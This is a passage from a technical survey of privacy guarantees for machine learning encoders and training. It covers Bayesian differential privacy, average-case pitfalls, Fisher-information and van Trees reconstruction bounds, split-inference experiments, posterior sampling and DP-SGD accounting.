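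For T steps, the published theorem averages e^(TλD) at each step, takes the T-th root and multiplies the results. The product is a valid upper bound and is exact in the example. Triastcyn and Faltings report little loss in practice from using this bound instead of swapping the product and the average.

Even when the accounting is right, BDP's lower ε doesn't mean that the model leaks less. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) stress in *That which we call private* that the choice of analysis can't change the privacy loss of a concrete mechanism. They were discussing refinements such as Rényi DP, which bound the same worst-case loss more tightly and assume nothing new about the attacker. BDP's ε is lower mostly because it describes the privacy loss for typical records instead of all records.

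The paired figures also don't always describe the same model. In some experiments, Triastcyn and Faltings used less noise for BDP to speed up training. In the published version, this let the BDP model reach 96% accuracy on MNIST within 50 epochs (passes over the data), while the DP model needed hundreds. In such cases the listed DP ε is for the model trained with more noise, and the BDP model's own worst-case ε is higher.

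The Bayesian ε can itself leak information, because the accountant computes it from the private records. Triastcyn and Faltings looked for such leakage by comparing gradient distances among training images with those among test images, and found no statistically significant difference in mean or variance. They present this as evidence that the leakage is small, but don't prove a bound for these experiments.

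Another experiment more closely resembles a stochastic encoder. For two tabular datasets, the model learned a probability distribution over weights and released samples from it. On one dataset, which contains physical measurements of abalones, the preprint's ε fell from 7.6 to 0.5. The guarantee covers only the samples, so the distribution's parameters must stay secret, as must an encoder's μ(x) and σ(x). Each additional sample increases the privacy loss.

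### The case for a typical-case guarantee

Supporters of typical-case guarantees argue that the worst-case attacker is unrealistic. Ordinary DP on a dataset protects one record even from someone who knows all the others and can run any attack. Real attackers rarely know so much. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, point out that models with ε of 8 or more have resisted the best known attacks for identifying training records, even though the formal guarantee at that level is almost meaningless.

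Developers also know roughly what data to expect. Triastcyn and Faltings give the example of a model trained on electrocardiograms. A worst-case guarantee requires enough noise to hide whether the heart recordings included a piece of music, although the probability of such a record may be far smaller than δ. They add that companies won't accept a large loss of accuracy to protect extreme outliers. In practice, companies therefore choose a large ε, from which most users can't infer how well they are protected.

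Triastcyn and Faltings propose keeping the worst-case guarantee alongside the Bayesian one. Both can be calculated for the same noise if the developer clips each record's influence. The smaller Bayesian ε then applies to typical records, and the larger worst-case ε applies to any other record.

This last argument depends on the size of the fallback. For CIFAR-10 it is ε = 8, which the same paper elsewhere criticises as barely better than no guarantee. In the population of 1,000 it is 98. A Gaussian encoder without limits on its means and variances may have no finite fallback. Adding BDP to a strong worst-case guarantee does no harm, but BDP is most attractive when that guarantee is weak.

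### Side information and outliers

Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*, object that a distribution in a privacy definition describes what the attacker knows, whereas in ordinary statistics it describes how the data arose. A distribution can approximate the data well but still be a poor approximation of the attacker's knowledge. For example, if one of two testing centres rounds its measurements to whole numbers, a normal model still estimates the mean well, but the exact decimals of that mean may reveal that someone used the other centre.

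Side information can also arrive after the release. Steinke and Ullman imagine an employer who learns that two employees have expensive medical conditions. This identifies no one until the employer recalls that the number was one before a particular person joined. Unlike a scientific study, a disclosure cannot be retracted when the assumptions behind it turn out to be wrong.

Typical-case guarantees can fail to protect outliers even without a clever attacker. Under a normal model with standard deviation σ, replacing one of n records typically shifts the mean by about σ/n, so a typical-case guarantee needs very little noise. Steinke and Ullman give the example of releasing the average wealth of 100 Amazon employees who tested positive for COVID-19. If the average is over a billion dollars, readers can guess that Jeff Bezos is in the sample and therefore tested positive.

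Their weight-vector attack shows that such a guarantee can fail even when the data follow the assumed distribution exactly. Each of n people has d features and one secret label, all independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. An analyst submits weights w₁, …, w_d and receives a noisy version of

q = Σᵢ (label of person i) · Σⱼ wⱼ · (feature j of person i).

Suppose n = 100, d = 10,000 and every weight is +1 or −1. For a random person, the inner sum adds 10,000 random signs and has a standard deviation of 100. Noise with a standard deviation of 1,000 is ten times as large, and the exact Bayesian cost at λ = 1 is 0.01. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the best λ gives ε ≈ 1.4.

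An attacker who already knows the first person's features can submit them as the weights. Each of that person's features times its weight is then 1, so the person contributes +10,000 or −10,000, depending on the secret label. The other 99 people together contribute a random amount with a standard deviation of 995. Combined with the noise, the total standard deviation is about 1,410. The answer is therefore, on average, seven standard deviations from zero on the side that matches the label, and an attacker who guesses the label from the answer's sign is wrong less than once in a trillion tries.

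The target's contribution is ten standard deviations of the added noise, the same as the outlier's in the population of 1,000. The accountant detected that outlier because its probability was 1 in 1,000. Here a random person matches all 10,000 weights with probability 2^(−10,000), which is too small for the exponential average to detect. The target is still certain to match, because the attacker chose the weights to fit the target.

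Worst-case accounting takes this choice into account. Changing the label can move the answer by 20,000, and with noise of that standard deviation, the attacker would be right only 69% of the time. The attack also works with partial knowledge. If the weights match three quarters of the target's features, perhaps because they come from a relative's genome, the attacker is still right 99.98% of the time at the original noise level.

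This exact attack doesn't apply to a text encoder, because the observer doesn't choose a query, but side information still changes the relevant distribution. If an observer knows that a code came from one of ten people, including the outlier, the outlier's probability becomes 1/10. The leakage figure then rises from 93.1 to 97.7, and any argument that the outlier was rarer than δ no longer holds.

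### Repeated releases

Worst-case guarantees for separate releases add up without any assumption about what the attacker learned from the earlier ones. *On the ‘Semantics’ of Differential Privacy* (2008) explains that this lets a designer build a private scheme without knowing which other organisations will publish data about the same people. Steinke and Ullman say that average-case definitions lack comparably strong composition. In their employer example, an earlier count and a later count are each harmless alone, but the difference between them reveals private information.

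Triastcyn and Faltings prove composition for BDP, but only for a sequence of releases that all appear in the same accounting and refer to the same μ. The theorem doesn't cover a later attacker whose knowledge differs from μ.

The difficulty is even greater for definitions that use the attacker's uncertainty in place of noise. *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* (Breutigam and Reischuk, 2026) studies one such definition, statistical privacy, in which the attacker knows the distribution of the database entries but not their values. An exact total can then hide one person's entry because the other entries vary. But each further answer reveals something about those other entries, which leaves less uncertainty to protect that person's entry. Earlier work avoided this problem by assuming that much of the database changes between queries.

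Breutigam and Reischuk leave the database fixed and divide it at random into as many parts as there are queries. They use each part to answer one query, so a person's entry influences only one answer, and the attacker doesn't know which. The overall δ is then the average of the δs for the individual queries, weighted by part size. Smaller parts give less accurate answers, but Breutigam and Reischuk construct cases where this method allows significantly more queries than DP at the same privacy parameters and loss of accuracy.

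### Four axioms that lead back to DP

Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025), in *Differential privacy from axioms*, ask whether any weaker definition could keep the strong composition of DP. They consider any rule that assigns a privacy level to an algorithm on n records, with lower levels meaning more privacy, and impose four axioms:

- Preprocessing the data, by reordering the records or by mapping their values to other values, must not worsen the privacy level.
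- A private algorithm must not be blatantly non-private. This means that an attacker must not be able to recover 90% of the records from its output when the data distribution is so spread out that guessing them would be hopeless.
- Running ℓ algorithms of level ε on the same data must give a level of roughly ε · ℓ^c for some c below 1, so that the total grows more slowly than the number of algorithms.
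- With k times as many records, some algorithm must do the same job at a level of about 1/k.

They prove that whenever an algorithm is private under any such rule, even if it is not DP itself, an (ε, δ)-DP algorithm can solve the same statistical tasks with polynomially more records.

The proof starts from an algorithm whose output changes noticeably between two random datasets. When the values of the records are relabelled at random, a single run reveals roughly one bit about which dataset was the input, and about m log m runs with different relabellings reveal nearly all of its m records. The first axiom makes each run as private as the original algorithm, but the second implies that the runs together are not private. Strong composition then implies that even a single run has a substantial privacy loss. The fourth axiom guarantees an equivalent algorithm with a smaller loss, so the output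 of that equivalent must be stable, and a known method converts stable algorithms into DP ones.

Blanc and colleagues also show what happens without each axiom. If a privacy rule may depend on the order of the data, an algorithm that publishes the first half of its dataset can count as perfectly private. If the rule may depend on the data values, it can permit publishing the whole dataset whenever one value fills 60% of it. Linear composition, the most that three earlier average-case definitions offer, also permits publishing half the dataset. Rényi DP at order 2 satisfies all four axioms after a suitable rescaling.

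BDP with a fixed μ fails the first axiom. For the ordinary input in the population of 1,000, the encoder satisfies strong BDP with δ = 0.001 and any ε above zero. If preprocessing maps half of all inputs to the outlier before encoding, ε must be about 79 at the same δ. Blanc and colleagues justify the axiom by saying that a leak about one possible person is as bad as a leak about any other. Defenders of typical-case guarantees reject this principle, so Blanc and colleagues' theorem can't settle the dispute.

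The theorem also doesn't directly cover an encoder that handles one text at a time. Its equivalence concerns statistical tasks, in which an algorithm learns about a distribution from many independent records, but an encoder has to convey something about the particular text it received. The fourth axiom and the conversion to DP both require additional records, and a user with one text has none to add. The theorem leaves open whether similar axioms would require encoders to satisfy local DP.

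### Attackers with limited knowledge

Many proposals still treat the target's record as a worst case but assume that the attacker knows less about other people. Lowy and colleagues' practical membership privacy assumes that the attacker knows 2n records, a random half of which formed the dataset, and tries to tell whether a given record was in that half. For certain groups of records, one standard mechanism with ε = 7.5 under DP has a value of only 0.1 under this definition, so an attacker who starts from even odds can guess correctly at most 52.5% of the time.

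This relaxation doesn't help an encoder. With n = 1, the attacker knows two texts and tries to tell which one produced the code, and the guarantee must hold for every pair. That is local DP, and Lowy and colleagues prove that the two definitions coincide in this case up to a factor of two in δ. Statistical privacy also reduces to local DP when the database has a single entry, because there are no other entries to make the attacker uncertain. BDP doesn't, because it averages over the differing record itself.

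Assuming that an attacker has only partial knowledge raises questions that ordinary DP avoids. Desfontaines, writing as Ted, distinguishes passive attackers, who know some records, from active ones, who can insert records, for instance by running bots on an online service. A worst-case definition such as ordinary DP covers both. According to the abstract of *Differential privacy with partial knowledge*, earlier partial-knowledge definitions have problems with correlated data and don't state precisely which attacker they describe.

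A different approach leaves the DP guarantee alone and changes how people interpret it. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, start from the probability p that an attacker's guess would succeed without the output. Under pure ε-DP, the output can raise this probability to at most

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p).

For a single target, this is the Bayes cap from the discussion of log-odds. Swanberg and colleagues extend it to attacks on many people at once and to guesses that only need to be close to count as successful. With several targets, the attacker's prior beliefs about different people must be independent.

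They use the bound to calculate what ε would protect a secret in a language model's training data. They require an advantage of at most 0.05, where the advantage is the rise in the success probability divided by the largest possible rise. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε = 17.8 is enough to protect a random nine-digit number, because a guess starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of being right. Names in the Enron emails require ε = 2.37, since the surrounding text often makes them predictable. Nine-digit passwords require ε = 0.25, because many people choose 123456789.

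People with common secrets therefore need the strictest guarantee against this attack, whereas under BDP people with rare records lose protection. These findings are compatible because an attacker needs little evidence to guess a common password, while a rare text can change the code so much that the attacker gets overwhelming evidence.

This method carries over to encoders, unlike the definitions that assume the attacker knows less about other records, because p describes the attacker's uncertainty about the target. At ε = 10, an attacker who considers a million texts equally likely can identify the right one with a probability of at most 2.2%. If the attacker has narrowed the choice to 100 equally likely texts, the maximum is 99.6%.

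Someone still has to choose p. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) uses an odds ratio: the attacker's odds that a person has a sensitive trait if the person is in the dataset, divided by the odds if the person is not. An agency decides how large a rise in this ratio it will tolerate at each prior value, and this determines ε. It might accept a tenfold rise from 0.1, because the attacker would still think participants no more likely than other people to have the trait. But the paper acknowledges that the agency generally doesn't know the attacker's prior.

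Swanberg and colleagues likewise warn that practitioners might use their bounds to justify weaker protection where the assumptions don't hold. In their method, a wrong p affects only how the guarantee is interpreted, and the underlying ε still holds for every attacker. When the guarantee itself depends on the assumption, the protection can fail if the assumption is wrong. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) makes this point about auxiliary data, which can make an earlier release unsafe if they later become widely available.

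## How well an attacker can reconstruct the input

A Rényi bound limits how well an observer can tell two candidate inputs apart. An attacker with no short list of candidates has the harder task of reconstructing the input from its code. Anyone who can reconstruct inputs well can also tell them apart. If two inputs are a distance h apart and the reconstruction lands within h/2 of the true one, the attacker only has to pick the nearer of the two. When the two inputs are equally likely and a Gaussian encoder's means for them lie one standard deviation apart, no test can pick the right one more than 69% of the time, so an attacker can't reconstruct the true input to within h/2 more often than that.

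An attacker may be able to tell two given inputs apart and still be unable to reconstruct an input accurately. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (Guo, Karrer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a number between 0 and 100, such as an age. At ε = 2, pure DP lets an observer choose correctly between two given ages up to 88% of the time. But an attacker whose estimates of the age are right on average still has a standard error of nearly 20 years.

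### Fisher information and small changes to the input

The two tasks are most closely related when the candidate inputs are close together. Let the alternative to x be x + h for a small change h, and let L be the privacy loss in favour of x. For small losses, the formula for normal losses holds approximately:

D_α ≈ mean + (α − 1) · variance/2.

The average of e^(−L) over the codes from x is always 1, which forces the mean of L to be about half its variance. The divergence is therefore about α/2 times the variance. To first order, L = −h·s(z), where s(z) is the gradient of log q(z|x) with respect to the input. This gradient has mean zero, so the variance of L is hᵀI(x)h, with

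I(x) = E[s(z) s(z)ᵀ].

The matrix I(x) is the Fisher information of the code about the input, and

D_α ≈ (α/2) · hᵀI(x)h.

Van Erven and Harremoës credit this result to Haussler and Opper but knew of no reference that stated its exact conditions. *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (2026) uses Fisher information in this way to bound the leakage of a synthetic data generator. Its numerical estimates agreed well with the local bounds when the generator's parameters changed by less than 1, but larger changes needed a separate, probably looser bound.

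For an encoder that adds Gaussian noise to a smooth function, z = f(x) + σe, the log-density is −‖z − f(x)‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Let J be the Jacobian of f, the matrix of derivatives of each code coordinate with respect to each input coordinate. The gradient is then Jᵀ(z − f(x))/σ², or Jᵀe/σ. The coordinates of e are independent with variance 1, so E[eeᵀ] is the identity matrix and

I(x) = JᵀJ/σ².

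The equal-noise formula from earlier leads to the same result, because f(x + h) − f(x) is about Jh.

If σ also depends on the input, the spread of the codes leaks information too. With the same σ(x) for all m code coordinates, this dependence adds 2m · (∇log σ)(∇log σ)ᵀ to the Fisher information.

To leading order in h, α only scales the divergence, so the expansion can't capture how heavy tails affect high orders more than low ones. For the earlier pair with equal means and variances of 1 and 0.4, the expansion around variance 1 gives a divergence of 0.09 at order 1 and 0.18 at order 2. The true values are 0.29 and infinity.

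Fisher information can also miss a large difference between distant inputs. If f(x) = tanh(100x) and σ = 0.1, the function is almost flat at x = 1 and the Fisher information there is practically zero. But the means for x = 1 and x = −1 are 2 apart, so the order-2 divergence between them is 400, and the code reveals the sign of x.

### The order-2 bound

Order 2 has a direct link to reconstruction error. Suppose an attacker's estimate x̂ of a one-dimensional input is unbiased, which means that it equals the true input on average, whatever that input is. Write r(z) = q(z|x+h)/q(z|x). The average estimate is x + h under one input and x under the other, so

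h = E[(x̂ − x)(r − 1)], with z drawn from q(z|x).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, h² is at most E[(x̂ − x)²] times E[(r − 1)²]. Since r has mean 1, the second factor is E[r²] − 1, and E[r²] is e^(D_2) by the definition of the order-2 divergence of q(z|x+h) from q(z|x). Therefore

E[(x̂ − x)²] ≥ h² / (e^(D_2) − 1).

Statisticians call this the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound. It holds for every h, so an analyst can use whichever h gives the largest value.

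If the encoder releases z = x + e with σ = 1, then D_2 = h². The lower bound on mean squared error is 0.075 at h = 2, 0.58 at h = 1 and 0.995 at h = 0.1, and it approaches 1 as h approaches 0. This limit is tight because an attacker who uses z as the estimate of x has a mean squared error of exactly 1.

For small h, e^(D_2) − 1 is about h²I(x), and the bound becomes 1/I(x), the Cramér–Rao bound. With d input coordinates, the corresponding bound on the mean squared error per coordinate is Tr(I(x)⁻¹)/d. This is at least d/Tr(I(x)), which is easier to compute. Guo and colleagues call Tr(I(x))/d the diagonal Fisher information loss, or dFIL, so the simpler bound is 1/dFIL.

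Guo and colleagues applied the order-2 bound to training data, with the trained model in place of the code. If a value can lie anywhere in a range of length M, some other possible value is always at least M/2 away from it. Setting h = M/2, with a worst-case order-2 bound of ε, gives an error of at least M²/(4(e^ε − 1)). This lower bound can be very loose. For a mechanism that adds noise of standard deviation σ to the value, ε is M²/σ². At M = 3σ, the formula gives about 0.0003σ², but the true minimum for an unbiased attacker is σ².

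In *Guarantees of confidentiality via Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bounds*, Chaudhuri, Guo and colleagues (2024) computed the bound for noisy neural network features. For each image, they searched for a large change h in the input that barely changes the features. Any h gives a valid bound, so an imperfect search only weakens the result. The method also works when f has no derivative. At noise levels that reduced accuracy only slightly, the bounds were close to useful for small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but too weak for standard networks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

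### Attackers who use a prior

The bound applies only to unbiased attackers, which excludes anyone who knows roughly what inputs to expect. Suppose z = sin(x) + e. The inputs 0 and 2π have the same code distribution, so D_2 = 0 and the order-2 bound is infinite, because no estimate can be right on average for both. But an attacker who knows that x lies between −1 and 1 can guess 0 every time with a squared error of at most 1.

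The evidence from Guo and colleagues has the same problem. They trained a classifier to separate images of the digits 0 and 1, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the Fisher bound on the error exceeded 1 for every training image. They treated an error of 1 as perfect privacy. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, object that an attacker who ignores the model and guesses ½ for every pixel has an error of at most ¼. In another experiment by Guo and colleagues, an attack had an error below the Fisher bound on some images, probably because the attack was biased.

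Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, removed the restriction with the van Trees inequality, a Bayesian version of the Cramér–Rao bound. For inputs drawn from a density π, any attacker's mean squared error per coordinate is at least

1 / (E[dFIL(x)] + Tr(S)/d).

Here S is the average of ∇log π(x) ∇log π(x)ᵀ, which measures how tightly the prior constrains the input. For a one-dimensional input with a standard normal prior and noise of standard deviation 10, the Cramér–Rao bound is 100, but always guessing 0 gives a mean squared error of 1. The van Trees bound is 1/(0.01 + 1) ≈ 0.99, which the best attacker attains.

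The bound now holds for every attacker, but only on average over inputs. Maeng and colleagues explain that this is unavoidable because, for any fixed x, an attacker who always guesses x is exactly right when x is the input. A bound that holds for each input separately must therefore restrict which attackers it covers.

### The instance encoding experiments of 2023

Maeng and colleagues studied instance encoding, which means sharing an encoded version of each record instead of the record itself. In split inference, a common form, a user's device runs the first layers of a neural network and a server runs the rest. To turn the first layers into a stochastic encoder, they replaced operations that have no derivative with smooth ones and added Gaussian noise to its output.

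Their first test used Gaussian data with 784 coordinates and a random linear encoder. An unbiased attack matched the Cramér–Rao bound, a biased attack violated it, and the van Trees bound held for both. For images, they had to estimate S from data. Natural images don't have a smoothly varying density, so they first added noise to the images. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, the van Trees bound held on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but with 0.01, an attack on CIFAR-10 violated it, probably because the estimate of S was too low. They therefore describe the bound as a guideline when S is estimated from data.

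They then measured how accurate split inference remains at a chosen 1/dFIL. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 image classifier and for DistilBert, a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The original accuracies were 92.7% for ResNet-18 and 91.0% for DistilBert.

| Layers on the device | Images, 1/dFIL = 10 | Images, 1/dFIL = 100 | Reviews, 1/dFIL = 10 | Reviews, 1/dFIL = 100 |
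|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 74.4% | 58.0% | 82.8% | 81.9% |
| Some | 91.4% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 82.2% |
| Many | 92.4% | 87.6% | 83.0% | 82.8% |

These figures include three optimisations: training with similar noise, compressing the code, and penalising sensitivity to the input. Without them, the middle row's image accuracy at 1/dFIL = 10 was only 22%. But they didn't always help. With many layers on the device and 1/dFIL = 10, noise alone gave 90.3% accuracy on reviews.

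For text, the attacker estimated the token vectors and looked up the nearest word for each. When 1/dFIL was 10⁻⁵, the attack recovered a sample review sentence in full. When it was 1, the attack still recovered several words, including "often affecting journey", and at 10 the output was mostly unrelated words. So dFIL tracked the difficulty of these attacks, but a minimum error of 10 isn't believable for image data, because guessing the average image gives an error of about 1 if the pixels have unit variance, and less if they lie between 0 and 1.

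Maeng and colleagues also compared their method with order-2 Rényi DP. At the same unbiased error bound of 0.01, image classification accuracy was 87.5% with dFIL and 33% with Rényi DP. The comparison favours dFIL because the order-2 formula for a whole range is loose and Rényi DP also protects pairs of very different inputs. That protection conflicts with classification. Under pure local DP, a server can identify the correct class among ten equally likely ones with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 9), so 87.5% accuracy requires an ε of at least 4.1.

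The amount of noise in the comparison is also uncertain. Maeng and colleagues limit the code's length to C and print σ = (2C)²/ε, but the equal-noise formula gives this value for σ², not σ. If the experiment used the printed formula, it added the wrong amount of noise.

*InfoDecom* (2025) compares a newer defence for split inference with a baseline that sets its noise from a target dFIL. The baseline requires σ = √(Tr(JᵀJ)/(d · dFIL)). If a device recalculates σ for each input, σ itself carries information about the input, which the formula JᵀJ/σ² omits. The Rényi divergence between the output distributions for two inputs can then also be infinite.

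### Spectrum-aware bounds

The trace in dFIL adds up the information in all directions, so one well-preserved direction can hide the loss of many others. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, keep the whole matrix. For any attacker, their bound on the average error per coordinate is

(1/d) · Tr( (E[I(x)] + S)⁻¹ ).

Suppose the input is two independent standard normal numbers, and the encoder adds noise of standard deviation 0.01 to the first, releases the result, and discards the second. The 2023 bound is 2/(10,000 + 2), or 0.0002. The new bound is ½(1/10,001 + 1), or 0.50, which is the best attacker's error. The two bounds agree when the encoder and the prior are the same in every direction, and otherwise the new one is larger.

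The new method also gives a bound for deterministic encoders, for which the 2023 bound is zero. If the encoder ignores certain directions for practically every input, an attacker can only guess the input's position along them from the prior. The bound is then the trace of the inverse of S restricted to those directions, divided by d. A third extension covers LPIPS, which measures how different two images look by comparing their features in a neural network.

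With Gaussian data and linear encoders, the best possible attack's error exactly matched the new error bound. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, no attack violated the bound, but it was often loose for deep encoders. The LPIPS bound also held, but was looser and barely changed once the code had fewer coordinates than the input.

Two of the estimates behind these results weaken the guarantee for real images. Hwang and colleagues estimated S using publicly available diffusion models. In a consistency check, this worked better than the 2023 method but still sometimes underestimated S, which makes the bound too high. For deterministic encoders, they counted a direction as discarded if its eigenvalue was below 0.0001 times the largest. Without noise, an attacker can in principle amplify even a very faint signal, so only a threshold of zero is safe. The bound held in the tests at 0.0001 but failed at 0.01.

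### Entropy bounds for split inference

Other recent bounds start from entropy. *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization* (2025) proves that the minimum error per coordinate is at least

e^(2H(x|z)/d) / (2πe),

where H(x|z) is the entropy of the input that remains after the attacker sees the code. It then trains encoders to raise this entropy. The paper describes the bound as a measure of worst-case robustness, but the worst case is over attackers only. H(x|z) averages over inputs, so a few of them may be fully exposed.

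H(x|z) is the input's entropy minus the mutual information between x and z, and a worst-case Rényi bound of ε also limits the mutual information to ε. If the input is d independent standard normal numbers, the attacker's error is therefore at least e^(−2ε/d). With d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the error is at least 97% of that of a guess made without seeing z when ε = 10, and at least 77% when ε = 100. Reconstructing hundreds of independent numbers takes far more information than telling two inputs apart.

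Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, define leakage as −H(x̂|x), the attacker's certainty about its answer x̂ given the input x. By this definition, an attacker who always gives the same answer has infinite leakage despite learning nothing. They exclude this case by considering only unbiased attackers, and calculate the entropy from the determinant of the Fisher information. Their average-case theorem then gives an error bound of det(I)^(−1/d). In the example with one number kept and one discarded, the determinant is zero and the bound is infinite, although the attacker can read the first number almost exactly. Their measure still correlated well with the success of actual attacks.

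Deng and colleagues also give a worst-case bound based on Fano's inequality, which limits how often anyone can pick the right one of many candidates. Here the worst case is the input on which the strongest attacker does worst, so the bound shows only that at least one input is hard to reconstruct. It doesn't help a user whose input is easy to reconstruct.

| Bound | Attackers covered | Where the error bound holds |
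|---|---|---|
| Order-2 and Cramér–Rao | Unbiased only | For each input |
| Van Trees, including the spectrum-aware form | All | On average over inputs |
| Conditional entropy | All | On average over inputs |
| Worst-case Fano | All | For at least one input |

Fano's inequality suits text better than squared error does, since the distance between two sentences has no natural unit. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) uses it to limit an attacker's advantage in reconstructing data. In the inequality's basic form, an attacker who chooses among M equally likely texts is right with probability at most (I(X;Z) + ln 2)/ln M, where I(X;Z) is the mutual information between the text and its encoding, in nats. With a million texts and 2 nats, the attacker's success rate, averaged over the texts, is at most 19.5%.

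### A code that resists reconstruction but reveals an attribute

Suppose a record consists of 1,000 independent standard normal numbers, and the first is a sensitive test result. An encoder releases this result with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and discards everything else. The trace of the Fisher information is 100, so dFIL is 0.1 and 1/dFIL is 10, which Maeng and colleagues call relatively safe. The spectrum-aware bound is 0.999, compared with 1 for an attacker who never sees the encoder's output. Yet the attacker learns the test result to within about 0.1 and can tell 97% of the time whether it is above average.

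This can also happen with real data, because a useful code must reveal the answer to its task. Hwang and colleagues averaged all MNIST images of each digit and found that the average often looked much like an individual image. An attacker who knows only the label, which takes 3.3 bits, can therefore produce a recognisable copy. They conclude that no encoder can prevent this while allowing accurate classification. On CIFAR-10, the average cat looks little like any particular cat, so the label reveals much less of the image.

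One remedy is to bound the error for the sensitive attribute alone, which Bourne and Allison's framework allows because the analyst chooses which features of a record count. In the example, the van Trees bound for the test result by itself is 1/101, or about 0.01, which exposes the leak. But the analyst has to know in advance which attributes are sensitive. A worst-case Rényi bound exposes the leak without that knowledge, because two records that differ only by 1 in the test result have an order-2 divergence of 100.

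## What the encoder reveals about the records it was trained on

A bound on the code compares the codes that the encoder produces for x and x' with the same fixed weights. The encoder adds its noise only after training has set those weights, so the noise can't hide what they retain of the training records.

Suppose the weights contain a sentence of 20 different words that training copied from a patient's record. For each text x, the encoder computes m(x), the share of the sentence's words that also occur in x, and releases z = m(x) + e, where e is standard normal noise. The means for any two texts differ by at most 1, so the order-2 Rényi divergence between their code distributions is at most 1. Someone who sees one code can correctly identify which of two equally likely texts produced it at most 69% of the time. But anyone who has the weights can read the patient's sentence. Under local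 DP, users run the encoder on their own devices, so the developer has to give every user the weights.

Hiding the weights wouldn't solve the problem. An attacker who can only run the encoder can estimate m(x) with a standard error of 0.01 by submitting a single word 10,000 times and averaging the codes. The true value is 0.05 for a word in the sentence and 0 for any other word, so the attacker can recover the sentence's words one by one, even though every user's code still satisfies its bound.

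Protecting a patient whose record was used in training requires comparing the weights from two training sets that differ in that one record. If training is deterministic and the weights differ, their Rényi divergence is infinite at every order, so training, like encoding, has to be random. A bound on the weights then covers every code that other people later produce with them, because encoding is post-processing. If someone contributes a text to the training set and later encodes the same text, the total bound for that person is the sum of the bounds on the weights and the code.

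### Drawing the weights from a posterior

Bayesian statistics offers one source of randomness. The analyst multiplies the density of a prior distribution over the parameters by the probability of the training records under each parameter value, then rescales the result to get the posterior distribution. Releasing one random draw from the posterior, instead of the best-fitting value, is a randomised mechanism that needs no added noise.

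Geumlek, Song and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy Mechanisms for Posterior Sampling*, calculated the privacy of such a draw for exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the normal and the binomial. (They write λ for the order α.) With a matching prior, the posterior density has the form exp(T(θ)·η − C(η)). The records affect only η, and C(η) makes the density integrate to 1. The product P^α Q^(1−α) has the same form with a new η, so

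D_α(P‖Q) = [C(αη_P + (1−α)η_Q) − αC(η_P)] / (α−1) + C(η_Q).

Suppose each of n records is a yes or a no and the parameter is the frequency of yes. A Beta(a, b) prior acts like a earlier yes answers and b earlier no answers, and k yes answers among the records give the posterior Beta(a+k, b+n−k). If a = b, the worst case is a unanimous dataset in which one answer changes. Let Q be the posterior after n no answers and P the posterior after one of them becomes a yes. Here C is the logarithm of the Beta function, and at order 2 most factors cancel:

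D_2(Q‖P) = ln[ a/(a−1) · (b+n)/(b+n−1) ], for a > 1.

With 100 records, the divergence is 0.70 for a = b = 2, 0.11 for a = b = 10 and 0.015 for a = b = 100. With a flat prior, a = b = 1, it is infinite. Under this prior, a frequency near zero is highly plausible if everyone answers no but very implausible if even one person answers yes, so a draw near zero is strong evidence that nobody said yes. Geumlek and colleagues prove that the divergence is finite only for orders below 1 + min(a, b). Therefore no Beta prior gives pure DP, but for a = b = 10, the order-9 divergence gives ε ≈ 2.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

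A larger dataset barely improves this worst case. With a million records and a = b = 10, the order-2 divergence is still 0.105, because the answers might all be the same. If 100 records are split evenly, changing one answer gives a divergence of only 0.034.

An analyst who wants more privacy can strengthen the prior or give each record a weight below one. Either method can reach any Rényi bound at a chosen order, but the analyst then learns less from the data. In tests with logistic regression on three datasets, Geumlek and colleagues found that reducing the records' weight always gave better results than strengthening the prior. The analyst can also incorporate public data into the prior, which improves accuracy and usually privacy.

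For some models, more records do help. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling*, estimate the mean of normal data with known variance σ² under a normal prior with variance τ². The posterior variance is σ²/ω, where ω = n + σ²/τ², so the prior counts as σ²/τ² extra records. Replacing the value y with y' shifts the posterior mean but not its variance, and the equal-noise formula gives

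D_α = α(y − y')² / (2σ²ω).

If values can differ by up to 6σ and ω = 1,001, the order-2 divergence is at most 0.036. Removing a record also multiplies the posterior variance by ω/(ω−1). By the earlier rule for unequal variances, the divergence from the wider posterior to the narrower one is finite only for orders below ω. In linear regression, ω differs between records and is smallest for those with the most influence on the fit. These records have a larger divergence, and it is finite over a smaller range of orders.

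For logistic regression, Zhou and Liu also cut the earlier bound of Geumlek and colleagues by 75% when the two datasets differ only in one label. But all these results assume an exact draw from the posterior, which isn't feasible for a large neural network. Even for logistic regression, Geumlek and colleagues used an approximate sampler and left its effect on privacy to later work.

### DP-SGD and its Rényi accounting

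Developers of neural networks usually add noise during training instead. In the standard version of DP-SGD, each record enters a step's batch independently with probability p. The algorithm computes the gradient for each record in the batch and scales any gradient longer than C down to length C. It then sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and updates the weights.

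If a record were in every batch, its presence would shift the sum by at most C, and the divergence for one step would be α/(2σ²). Random batches reduce this, because the observer doesn't know which steps used the record. At order 2, the bound for one step becomes

ln[ 1 + p²(e^(1/σ²) − 1) ].

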